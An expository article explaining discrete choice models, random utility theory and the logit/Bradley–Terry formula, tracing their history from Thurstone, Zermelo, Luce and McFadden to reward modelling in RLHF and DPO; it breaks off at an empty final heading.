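# Discrete choice models and random utility theory in learning from human preferences

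## What is a discrete choice model, and why does learning from preferences need one?

A discrete choice model gives the probability that a person will pick each option in a finite set. Transport planners use such models to forecast how many commuters will drive and how many will take the bus, and market researchers use them to predict which car people will buy. Developers of language models use them to turn people's choices between a language model's answers into a numerical score, then train the language model to give answers that score higher.

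Learning from preferences starts with comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. The prompt is a question on how to respond to a professor's email about a delayed assignment. One answer suggests a polite acknowledgement and includes a draft that apologises and promises a new date. The other begins, "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." A rater (a person who compares answers) reads both and clicks on the polite one.

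### From a click to a number

That click only puts two answers in order. Scores of 2 and 1 fit it, and so do scores of 100 and −5. If raters were perfectly consistent, more clicks would not help much. Comparing every pair of answers would produce a complete ranking, but any set of numbers in the same order would fit that ranking equally well. TFResource's *Chapter 3 Utility-based Choice Theory*, part of a self-instructing course in travel modelling, makes the same point about commuters. If people always take the option they value most, any function that preserves the order of those values predicts the same choices.

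Training a language model takes more than a ranking of its answers. The model draws its answer to a prompt at random from many possible ones, and training changes their probabilities to raise the average score. That average depends on how much better one answer is than another. Suppose one model writes an excellent email half the time and a useless one otherwise, while another always writes a passable one. Ranking the three emails isn't enough to determine which model is better.

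Training also needs scores for answers that nobody compared. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained models to summarise posts using reinforcement learning for a million episodes, each of which produced a summary that needed a score. Raters had seen fewer than 130,000 summaries, even if none appeared in more than one comparison.

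We can estimate the sizes of the gaps because people are not consistent. When two of the raters hired by Stiennon and colleagues judged the same pair of summaries, they agreed 72% of the time. Suppose that 95 raters in 100 prefer the polite email to the curt one, but only 55 in 100 prefer it to a slightly stiffer draft. We would naturally conclude that the first gap is larger than the second. A discrete choice model makes that inference exact, using a formula for how often people choose the better option given how much better it is. A developer can invert the formula to calculate the gap from the frequency. Koyejo writes in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, that the main assumption of choice models is that the extra value a person gets from one item over another is a function of how often they choose it.

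### The vocabulary, by bus and by car

Ben-Akiva's MIT lecture *Discrete Choice Analysis I* (2008) introduces the standard terms with the example of a worker who either drives to work or takes the bus. The options a person chooses from form the *choice set*. Train's standard textbook, *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, lists three requirements for a choice set: the options must exclude one another, they must cover every possibility, and there must be a finite number of them.

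Each option has a utility, a number that represents its value to the worker. An analyst can calculate part of this number, the *systematic utility* V, from things she can measure. For the bus, these might be the walk to the stop, the time on board and the fare, each multiplied by a weight that reflects how much it matters.

If V were the whole story, the probability of taking the bus would be 0 whenever the car had the higher V and would jump to 1 as soon as the bus overtook it. Actual commuters do not behave like that. As TFResource notes, workers with the same recorded characteristics and the same travel options choose differently, and some of them switch from day to day for no visible reason. So the analyst adds a random part, the *noise term*, written ε:

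U = V + ε

In Ben-Akiva's account, the noise term covers whatever the analyst does not know: attributes she did not record, differences in taste, measurement errors, and errors from using stand-ins for quantities she could not measure directly. For example, the worker may have relatives visiting that week or know that the 8:10 bus never has a free seat.

The worker takes the bus when V(bus) + ε(bus) is larger than V(car) + ε(car). The analyst cannot see the two noise terms, so she cannot predict the choice with certainty, but if she assumes a distribution for them she can work out how likely it is. That figure is the *choice probability*. With two options it depends on the difference in systematic utility:

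P(bus) = F(V(bus) − V(car))

The function F, which turns a difference in utility into a probability, is called the *link function*. It comes from the assumed distribution of the noise, and in the usual models it is shaped like a stretched S. TFResource's *Chapter 4 The Multinomial Logit Model* illustrates the curve with three options instead of two: driving alone, sharing a ride and taking public transport. The utilities of the last two stay fixed. As the utility of driving alone rises from −3 to 3 in steps of 1.5, its probability rises from 6% to 21%, 55%, 84% and 96%. A step changes the probability a lot when the options are close in utility, but very little when one is far ahead. Adding the same amount to all three utilities leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between utilities.

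When a rater compares two answers to a prompt, the choice set is that pair of answers. If the interface makes the rater pick one, with no "neither" button, the options cover every possibility, as the model requires. Machine-learning researchers call the systematic utility the *reward*, and Koyejo treats the two terms as equivalent. The noise term covers everything else that affects the choice, such as a hurried reading or a misunderstood prompt. The choice probability is the probability that the rater prefers the polite email.

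Developers nearly always use the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−d)), as the link function, where d is the difference in reward. This is the *logit* for two options, also called the *Bradley–Terry model*. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Solving for d puts the polite email about 2.9 points above the curt one, which it beat 95 times in 100, and 0.2 points above the stiff one, which it beat 55 times in 100.

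The biggest practical difference is how the systematic part of utility is calculated. A transport analyst can list a handful of attributes and estimate a weight for each. Nobody has such a list for emails, so developers use a neural network, called the *reward model*, that takes the prompt and the answer and outputs a single number. In both fields, utility depends on an option's features, so the model can evaluate options that nobody has yet chosen or refused. Planners use choice models to forecast how many travellers a proposed rail service would attract, one of the uses that TFResource's *Chapter 1 Introduction* describes. A reward model can likewise score an email that no rater has read. The accuracy of either prediction depends on how much the new option resembles the old ones.

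### RLHF in three steps

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses this choice model. It usually starts with a language model that developers have already trained to imitate good answers, many of them written by people. The developers then collect comparisons, fit a reward to them, and train the language model against that reward.

To collect comparisons, researchers sample several answers to the same prompt and ask raters which is best. Stiennon and colleagues showed their raters pairs of summaries, some written by the model in training, some by earlier versions of it, and some by the people who wrote the original Reddit posts. To gather comparisons faster, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked raters to rank four to nine answers at once. They then split each ranking into pairs, which gave 6 pairs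 for four answers and 36 for nine.

Fitting the reward uses the choice model. For each comparison, the reward model scores both answers, the link function converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the rater would choose as they did, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise that probability. Suppose the rater chose the polite email, but an untrained reward model scores it 0.2 and the curt one 0.8. The difference is −0.6, which gives the rater's actual choice a probability of only 35%. The adjustment raises the polite email's score and lowers the curt one's. Repeating this over tens of thousands of comparisons is ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation, a search for the rewards that make the recorded clicks most probable.

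Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison, so hardly any pair was judged often enough to give a frequency from which to recover the gap between its scores. The network can pool labels across pairs because it scores every answer with the same parameters. It can learn, for instance, how often raters favour courteous drafts over abrupt ones across thousands of different pairs, and set the gap accordingly. The zero point remains arbitrary, since only differences between scores affect the fit. Ouyang and colleagues fixed it by shifting all the scores until the answers written by their raters averaged zero.

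Training against the reward no longer involves raters. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this, none with human labels. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves further from the model it started as. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and its strength is the *KL weight*, τ. According to Stiennon and colleagues, one reason for the penalty is to stop the model from producing text too different from what the reward model was trained on. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

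The gains can be large. Stiennon and colleagues trained two models in this way, and raters preferred the smaller one's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) combines the fitting and the training into one step by adjusting the language model directly to match the comparisons, leaving the reward implicit. It uses the same logistic formula, so it makes the same assumptions about how raters choose.

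### Four assumptions

That picture has four parts.

1. *Each person has a stable utility.* The rater attaches a definite value to the polite email and another to the curt one. Those values would be the same tomorrow, and the same if other answers were on the screen.
2. *Departures from that utility are random noise of a known form.* If the rater clicks on the curt email despite valuing the polite one more, chance accounts for it, and the developers know the distribution that chance follows.
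3. *One utility serves all raters.* If one rater prizes courtesy and another prizes brevity, their clicks count as two noisy readings of a single reward.
4. *The options have independent noise.* Whatever happens to push a rater towards one draft has no bearing on how they see the other, even when the two drafts are nearly the same text.

Random utility theory requires only some of these four assumptions. A *random utility model* is any discrete choice model in which the chooser takes the option with the highest utility, and utility is a systematic part plus a random part. The theory therefore assumes that each person has a utility and that departures from the systematic part are random. It leaves the distribution of the noise open and allows the noise on one option to be correlated with the noise on another. It also allows people to have different preferences. In the notation of TFResource,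 every traveller has their own systematic utility, which can depend on income or household size.

The logit is one member of this family, and its simple formula comes from added restrictions on the noise. TFResource lists three: the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve; it is independent across options, with the same spread for each; and it is independent across people or observations, again with the same spread. An analyst who finds these restrictions too strict can use another random utility model, such as the *probit*, where the noise is normally distributed and may be correlated across options.

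The single utility for all raters comes from a third source, the choice of inputs to the model. The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues takes in a prompt and an answer, but no information about the rater. Koyejo observes that most machine-learning applications pool people in this way. A developer could keep the logit and fit a separate reward for each group of raters, or keep one reward for everybody and replace the logit with a probit.

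## Why does random utility lead to the logit formula?

Random utility theory does not specify the distribution of the noise, so deriving the logit formula requires a further assumption. Between the 1920s and the 1970s, researchers arrived at the formula in several ways while studying how people compare sensations, how to rate chess players, how choices change when an option disappears, and how many commuters a new railway will carry.

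### Tones and chess players

In 1927 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone was studying how people judge small differences. If a listener hears two tones of almost equal loudness and has to name the louder one, the answer varies from trial to trial. Thurstone proposed that each tone produces a sensation that varies at random around a fixed value, and that the listener names whichever tone produces the stronger sensation on that trial. He assumed that the sensations follow a normal distribution. The probability of naming tone 1 is then

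P(1 over 2) = Φ((v₁ − v₂)/σ)

where v₁ and v₂ are the fixed values, Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ measures the spread of the noise. The economist McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, identifies this as a random utility model, and it is the probit for two options.

Thurstone chose the normal distribution tentatively. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, quotes him suggesting that "Triangular and other forms of distribution might be tried". Thurstone thought that an experiment showing that the normal distribution fit best would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery yet in psychological measurement. He had no such experiment, but he kept the normal distribution because its results agreed closely with his data.

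A year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating chess players. He gave each player a positive strength s and set the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = s(A)/(s(A) + s(B))

If players A and B have strengths s(A) and s(B), A beats B with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), so a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered this formula in 1952, and it took their name (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). If V is the logarithm of s, the formula becomes the logistic function of V(A) − V(B), which developers fit to raters' choices.

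Zermelo's formula, which involves no sensations or noise, suits tournaments because, for a given schedule of games, the players' win totals are enough to estimate their strengths. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Reversing all three results leaves every total unchanged, so the estimates don't change either. Hamilton and colleagues show the converse, that if the totals contain all the information about strength, the probabilities must have the Bradley–Terry form.

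### Luce's axiom

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce began by asking how choice probabilities should change when the set of options changes. Suppose that a customer in a café chooses coffee 50% of the time, tea 30% and milk 20%, and then the milk runs out. Luce's *choice axiom* (1959) requires the remaining probabilities to grow in proportion. Coffee rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%, and tea to 37.5%, so the odds of coffee against tea remain 5 to 3.

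This property is called *Luce's IIA* (independence of irrelevant alternatives). It means that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name is a different one, about how a group ranks options.

Luce defended the axiom by imagining a choice made in stages. The customer might first narrow the menu to hot drinks and then pick one. The probability that she ends up with coffee is the probability that she settles on hot drinks multiplied by the probability that she picks coffee from them. Luce argued that, for a simple decision, this product should be the same whichever shortlist she uses. He accepted that a complex decision might well depend on the shortlist.

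The logit formula follows in a few lines. Let T be the full menu and S any smaller menu drawn from it. The axiom states that

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / (sum of P_T(k) over every k in S)

Now give each option a strength s(i) equal to P_T(i) times any positive constant. The constant cancels, which leaves

P_S(i) = s(i) / (sum of s(k) over every k in S)

With two options on the menu, this is Zermelo's formula. Writing V(i) for the logarithm of s(i) gives the logit for any number of options:

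P_S(i) = exp(V(i)) / (sum of exp(V(k)) over every k in S)

V summarises how often people choose each option, and the exponential appears only because V is on a logarithmic scale. The derivation does not use utility, noise or maximisation.

For pairs, the axiom means that odds multiply, a rule the statistician I. J. Good had proposed in 1955. If coffee beats tea at odds of 2 to 1 and tea beats milk at 3 to 1, coffee must beat milk at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so differences on a single scale can represent the odds. With Thurstone's normal curve, the same first two odds imply that coffee beats milk 87% of the time. Luce published a table showing that the two models' predictions for pairs were virtually identical.

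### What utility maximisation rules out by itself

Luce's axiom leaves open whether the customer is maximising anything. In 1960, the economists H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak proved that any choice probabilities obeying the axiom can come from some random utility model. For three or four options, they also worked out which choice probabilities are consistent with random utility when the analyst assumes nothing about the shape of the noise.

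McFadden's survey reviews the case of three options (coffee, tea and milk). Whatever the noise, the customer's utilities put these in one of six orders on each occasion, ignoring ties. A random utility model therefore amounts to a probability for each order. Whenever she would choose coffee from all three, coffee ranks above tea, so she would also choose it if only coffee and tea were available.

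In a random utility model, adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing another option. If someone chooses coffee over tea 60% of the time, adding a third drink can't raise the probability of choosing coffee above 60%. An experiment that found such an increase would be evidence against the logit, the probit and every other random utility model, unless the new drink changed the utilities of coffee and tea.

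No ranking can put coffee ahead of tea, tea ahead of milk and milk ahead of coffee. At most two of the three can hold at once, so their probabilities sum to at most 2. Random utility therefore also rules out a cycle in which each drink beats the next 70% of the time, since the total would be 2.1. It allows a cycle at 60%, where the total is 1.8. The logit formula does rule out the 60% cycle, because odds of 1.5 to 1 for coffee over tea and for tea over milk imply odds of 2.25 to 1 for coffee over milk, while the cycle has milk beating coffee.

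McFadden and Marcel Richter extended this reasoning to any number of options in 1970 and 1971. In their test, we list any choices from any menus, allowing repeats, and add up their probabilities. The total must not exceed the largest number of those choices that one person with a fixed ranking could make. Probabilities that pass this test for every possible list are consistent with random utility, but with more than a few options there are too many lists to check.

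### Deriving the logit from Gumbel noise

Block and Marschak's proof showed that some noise distribution yields Luce's rule, without identifying one. Two psychologists, Holman and Marley, found one, and Luce and Patrick Suppes reported their result in 1965. It is the Gumbel distribution, under which the probability that the noise falls below x is

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x))

Yellott calls this distribution the double exponential, and McFadden, confusingly, calls it the Weibull, a name that statisticians now give to a different one.

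The derivation starts by adding the noise to an option's systematic utility V(i). The probability that the total utility of option i falls below x is exp(−e^(−(x − V(i)))). Writing s(i) for exp(V(i)) simplifies this to

P(U(i) ≤ x) = exp(−s(i)·e^(−x))

Suppose option i has a utility of exactly x. The chooser picks it if every other option has a utility below x. Because the noise terms are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities for each other option. These are exponentials, so multiplying them adds their exponents and gives exp(−R·e^(−x)), where R is the sum of the other options' strengths.

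It remains to average over the possible values of x, giving each the weight that option i's own distribution assigns to it. That weight, the density, is s(i)·e^(−x)·exp(−s(i)·e^(−x)). Multiplying it by the previous expression gives s(i)·e^(−x)·exp(−S·e^(−x)), where S is the sum of all the strengths, option i's included. Apart from having s(i) in front instead of S, this is the density of a Gumbel variable with strength S. Any density integrates to 1, so the integral here is s(i)/S:

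P(i) = exp(V(i)) / (sum of exp(V(k)) over every option k)

With two options, the logit formula becomes 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in systematic utility. It takes this form because the difference between two independent Gumbel terms follows a logistic distribution.

So far the noise has had a fixed spread. Multiplying the noise by 1/β multiplies every V in the formula by β, the *rationality coefficient*. This coefficient is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden*, 2000). As β grows without limit, the probability that the chooser takes the option with the highest systematic utility approaches 1.

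In 1967, W. A. Thompson and J. Singh offered a psychological reason for using the Gumbel distribution, beyond the simple formula it gives. They supposed that a sensation results from many small independent stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, it tends towards a normal distribution, which gives Thurstone's model. If the strongest stimulus determines the sensation, it tends towards one of three distributions, depending on the stimuli. Hamilton and colleagues show that all three lead to the Bradley–Terry model. The Gumbel is the most important of the three because it arises when the stimuli are normal, lognormal, logistic or exponential. On this account, the logit model describes a rater who judges an email by the impression that strikes them most, and the probit model describes one who averages many impressions.

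### Why pairs cannot identify the noise

Yellott asked whether Gumbel noise is the only kind that yields Luce's rule when the noise terms are independent and all follow the same distribution. For choices between two options, other distributions also yield it. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick had shown in 1957 that such a model agrees with Luce's rule on pairs if and only if the differences between noise terms are logistic, and more than one distribution has logistic differences.

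The simplest example is the reversed Gumbel distribution, whose long tail points down instead of up. Reversing both noise terms only flips the sign of their difference, and the logistic distribution is symmetric, so the difference is still logistic. Suppose coffee's utility before noise is 0.69 higher than that of tea or milk. With either kind of noise, coffee beats tea two times in three, and milk two times in three. When all three drinks are on the menu, a chooser takes coffee 50% of the time with Gumbel noise and 53% of the time with reversed noise.

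Choices from three options can reveal which of these two choosers made them, but comparisons between pairs cannot, no matter how many there are. Yellott proved that if a model with independent, identically distributed noise agrees with Luce's axiom on both pairs and triples, its noise must be Gumbel. In his survey, McFadden reports a similar result of his own from 1973.

This matters for preference data because raters usually see two answers at a time. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of four to nine answers, which contain choices from larger sets, but treating each ranking as a batch of separate pairs ignores that information.

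Yellott suspected that choice probabilities for sets of three options would distinguish any two noise distributions that differ in more than location and scale. In a later note, Yellott built a counterexample with two different distributions that give identical choice probabilities for up to three options, but the result for the Gumbel distribution still holds.

Yellott also found a simpler principle that leads to the Gumbel. If one table has a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and another has ten identical copies of each, a person who may take only one drink should be equally likely to choose coffee at either table. He called this *invariance under uniform expansions of the choice set* and proved that, among models of this type, only the Gumbel guarantees it.

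If each cup has its own noise, the choice is between the best of the ten cups of each drink. The highest of ten Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted upwards by a constant. The shift is the same for all three drinks, so it cancels and the choice probabilities stay the same. The highest of ten normal draws varies less than a single draw, so with normal noise the favourite drink would win more often at the larger table. The principle that the probabilities should stay the same is plausible because every drink is multiplied equally. Luce's axiom also covers menus where only one option is multiplied, and Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that it then gives similar options too large a joint share. Later writers illustrate this problem with a red bus and a blue bus.

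### McFadden's railway forecast

Zermelo's model gives each player a strength and Luce's gives one to each option, so neither can predict how an option will do before anyone has chosen or refused it. McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (a 1972 working paper, published in 1974) made systematic utility depend on measured attributes, such as the fare and the time on board, with the same weights for every option. An analyst can estimate those weights from choices among existing options and then apply them to a new one. Statisticians and economists were already using logit models with several options, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits McFadden with deriving the formula from an economic theory of how a population chooses.

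McFadden tested his approach on the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) railway, which was being built around San Francisco. Planners at the time mostly used gravity models, which predict the traffic between two zones from their size and the travel time between them. Such models are hard to apply to a railway that does not yet exist. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers in 1972 and 1973, forecast how they would get to work, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, once the trains were running.

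The official forecast gave BART about 15% of journeys to work. As McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls, it rested loosely on gravity calculations, with some boosterism added. His own forecast was 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%. The forecasts for the other ways of getting to work were less accurate:

| Way of getting to work | Actual share, 1975 | McFadden's forecast | Error in percentage points |
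|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | −4.1 |

The team's near-perfect figure for BART was partly luck. McFadden writes that they were to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated how much it mattered whether people could reach a station by car or bus. They also overestimated the number of bus passengers by about a fifth.

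Even so, the forecast came far closer than the official one, which is good evidence for modelling individual choices from measured attributes. It is weak evidence for Gumbel noise, because a probit with the same attributes might have done as well and the official forecast did not come from a rival choice model.

### Deriving it from entropy

The logit can also arise without random utility. Zeng and colleagues present random utility alongside another account, *perturbed utility*, in which the chooser knows the value of each option exactly but chooses a set of probabilities instead of a single option. The chooser aims to maximise expected utility minus a penalty that depends on those probabilities. The penalty may represent a limited capacity to process information, or a dislike of ambiguity.

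The logit results when the cost is based on *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −(sum of p(i)·ln p(i) over every option i)

Entropy is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The chooser picks the probabilities that maximise

(sum of p(i)·V(i) over every option i) + H(p)/β

Choosing the best option every time maximises the first term but reduces the second to zero. The best compromise depends on how fast the total changes as p(i) increases, which is V(i) − (ln p(i) + 1)/β. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At the maximum no such swap can help, so this rate must be the same for every option. Hence ln p(i) equals β·V(i) plus a constant, and p(i) is proportional to exp(β·V(i)). Dividing by the sum over all options gives the logit formula.

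For two emails worth 1 and 0 points, with β equal to 1, always choosing the better email scores 1.00 in expected utility and zero in entropy, for a total of 1.00. Tossing a coin scores 0.50 in expected utility and 0.69 in entropy, for a total of 1.19. Choosing the better email with the logit probability of 73% gives a total of 1.31, the highest possible.

The choice of entropy leads to the logit formula here, just as the choice of Gumbel noise does in the random utility derivation. A different convex cost would generally give a different formula.

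A related derivation starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, meaning they accept an option that passes some threshold instead of searching for the best. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a paper on how robots can learn from human behaviour, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) translate this into the condition that a person's expected reward falls short of the best available by a fixed amount, ε.

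Many sets of probabilities satisfy that condition, and Jeon and colleagues select the one with the highest entropy. They follow the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who popularised the principle that a modeller who knows only an average should pick the distribution that adds the least further information. The result is again the logit, and ε determines β. In the example of the two emails, a shortfall of 0.05 means choosing the worse email 5% of the time and a β of 2.9. A shortfall of 0.27 gives a β of 1. Choosing by coin toss gives a shortfall of 0.5 and a β of 0, and someone who chooses worse than chance has a negative β.

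Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and the logit are equivalent, which is true of their version of satisficing but not of Simon's. In Simon's version, a person accepts any option above a threshold and never picks one below it, whereas the logit gives every option some chance of being chosen.

Their version also makes β depend on the options offered. Suppose the better email is worth 10 points more instead of 1, and the person still tolerates an average shortfall of 0.27 points. They now pick the worse email 2.7% of the time, which corresponds to a β of only 0.36. With β kept at 1, the logit formula would give less than 0.01%. A reward model fitted with a single β for all comparisons therefore does not describe someone with a fixed tolerance for error. Luce doubted that maximising entropy was a suitable principle for studying choice.

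### One formula, different choosers

The derivations differ in where the randomness comes from. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the psychological tradition of Thurstone and Luce treats an individual's choices as inherently random. McFadden treats each choice as fully determined and attributes the randomness to what the analyst does not know. In the perturbed utility account, the chooser randomises on purpose. In the satisficing account, the modeller uses entropy to fill in what the average does not determine.

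Some of these differences can't be detected in the usual data. McFadden points out that one person who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a population with fixed but different utility functions, where each person chooses once. Only repeated choices by the same person could distinguish the two, because someone with a fixed utility function would choose the same option every time.

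The logit formula can also be derived without assuming that anyone has utilities or preferences, or even makes a choice. Hamilton and colleagues derive it for a tournament by finding the win probabilities with the highest entropy among those that make each team's expected number of wins equal its actual number. The result is the Bradley–Terry model. A good fit between the logit and a set of clicks is therefore not evidence that raters experience Gumbel noise, obey Luce's axiom or weigh accuracy against effort.

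The accounts differ on what β measures, and therefore on what would change it. If β reflects unsteady impressions or the effort of attention, giving raters more time should raise it. If it reflects fixed differences in taste that the analyst has not recorded, more time would not change it, but recording more about each rater would raise it.

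## How did the logit come to be used in training language models?

The researchers who brought the logit into RLHF credited psychologists and statisticians for it. The connection to econometrics was mostly pointed out separately, by other people. Some economists trace the formula behind RLHF to their own field. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces a path from McFadden's logit to DPO through John Rust's models of repeated choice and a machine-learning method called inverse reinforcement learning. All of these are mathematically connected.

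### Robots and video games

RLHF in its modern form began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but find hard to define, such as a backflip. A rater watched two one- to two-second clips of the agent and marked the better one. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to maximise that reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

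Each clip contains many steps, and the network gives every step its own reward. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the choice depends on the totals, R₁ and R₂:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If clip 1 earns 0.05 more than clip 2 at each of 20 steps, the totals differ by 1 and the rater should prefer clip 1 in 73% of comparisons. A plain sum implies that the rater doesn't care when in the clip the good moments come. Christiano and colleagues note that giving later steps less weight would also have been reasonable.

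They credit this formula to Bradley and Terry, and describe it as a special case of the "Luce–Shephard choice rule". This rule is Luce's formula, also named after the psychologist Roger Shepard, who had studied how people generalise from one stimulus to similar ones. They also compare the rewards to Elo ratings, which predict the result of a chess game from the difference between two players' points. Their reference list includes Bradley and Terry, Luce, Shepard and Elo, but not McFadden, Rust or Thurstone.

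They say their method as a whole most closely follows earlier work on reinforcement learning from preferences, including a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli whose method also used comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. They may have read work they didn't cite, but the paper offers no evidence that RLHF took its formula from econometrics, so anyone who claims it did needs evidence from elsewhere.

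Christiano and colleagues made two additions to the basic formula. Raters could call two clips equally good, and the training algorithm then counted half a vote for each, which pulls the two totals together. (If a rater could not compare the clips at all, the pair was dropped.) The second addition was a 10% chance that the rater answers at random:

P(rater picks clip 1) = 0.9 × P(clip 1 over clip 2) + 0.05

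"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) modifies the logit by assuming a 10% chance that the rater chooses between the two clips at random. This keeps the probability of choosing either clip between 5% and 95%, however far apart the clips are. The stated reason is that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, even on easy comparisons. Under the plain logit, a rater facing a gap of 10 points would pick the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons, so one accidental choice would count as strong evidence that the gap is smaller. The formulas in the first papers on language models leave this correction out.

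Some of the experiments replaced the human rater with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Neither the logit nor the 10% rule describes such a rater, since it never makes a mistake. Yet on the robot tasks, agents trained on 1,400 of its answers did slightly better than agents trained directly on the true reward. The logit can therefore be useful for training even when it misdescribes the chooser, so the success of RLHF is only weak evidence that people choose the way the logit assumes.

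### Learning rewards from behaviour

A second group of machine-learning researchers had been using the logit in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts with a record of what someone did, such as the routes a taxi driver took, and looks for the reward that the person was pursuing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. The first methods looked for a reward that made the person's behaviour better than every alternative by some margin. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the difficulty with this approach, which is that real drivers take wrong turns and care about things that nobody recorded.

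In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir modeled a person as likely, but not certain, to take good actions. They set the probability of an action proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking it. Machine-learning researchers call such a person *Boltzmann-rational*, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used the same exponential for the energy of molecules.

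Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached a similar formula in 2008 by maximising entropy. They chose probabilities for whole routes that matched the average features of the routes drivers had taken, such as the share of motorway driving, and were otherwise as spread out as possible. A route's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. As Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) recount in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the data came from GPS devices in the taxis of 25 drivers. The model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in data not used to fit it.

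Ziebart's formula for routes looks just like the 2017 formula for clips, except that the driver chooses among all possible routes and the rater between two clips. Christiano and colleagues do not cite Ziebart. They do cite a 2016 paper by Chelsea Finn and colleagues that extended his method to neural networks, but as an example of learning rewards on a large scale, not as the source of their formula.

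### The same model in economics

Economists had been solving a very similar problem since the 1980s. In 1987 Rust studied how the maintenance manager of a bus depot decided when to replace engines. An old engine costs more to run, but replacing it is expensive and can be postponed. McFadden's model covers a choice made once, whereas the manager's decision each month affected the choices he would face later.

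Rust's method, now called *dynamic discrete choice*, adds Gumbel noise to each option in each period. The manager sees the noise, and the analyst doesn't. The choice probabilities again take the logit form:

P(a in state s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(Q(s, k)) over every action k)

Here s is the state of the engine and Q(s, a) is the value of action a, including its consequences:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × (expected value of V in the next period)

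The reward r is what the manager gets this month, and δ discounts the future. V is the value of being about to choose, before the noise is known:

V(s) = ln(sum of exp(Q(s, k)) over every action k)

This last formula holds because the maximum of several Gumbel variables is also a Gumbel variable, and its mean depends on the logarithm of the summed exponentials.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that this model is equivalent to the later version of Ziebart's method, in which there is no noise and the agent receives a bonus for the entropy of its own choices. In both, the expected value of a choice before it is made is the same logarithm, which for two options worth 1 and 0 is ln(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31. An agent who sees mean-zero Gumbel noise added to each option and always takes the better one gets 1.31 on average. For Ziebart's agent, 1.31 is the best total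 of expected utility and entropy, as with the two emails in the entropy derivation. Since both agents value the future equally, they make the same choices with the same probabilities, and no one can tell from a record of behaviour which agent produced it.

The match is not exact for every kind of Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Rawat and Rust point out that people in Ramachandran and Amir's model make errors now but plan as if they will never make another, so they value the next choice at the maximum, 1 in the example, instead of 1.31.

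The two fields seem to have arrived at this model independently. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) remarks that economists developed the same formula "from a completely different analysis" and calls for more exchange between the fields. Three years later, Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues still presented random utility as a new idea in inverse reinforcement learning. They used it to model car journeys past 272 roadside sensors in Fortaleza, Brazil, and proved that the maximum-entropy method is a special case. Rawat and Rust observe that the group had rediscovered dynamic discrete choice.

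So Rawat's line from McFadden to DPO correctly shows which models are equivalent, but the early RLHF papers don't support it as a history of who learned from whom.

### From clips to text

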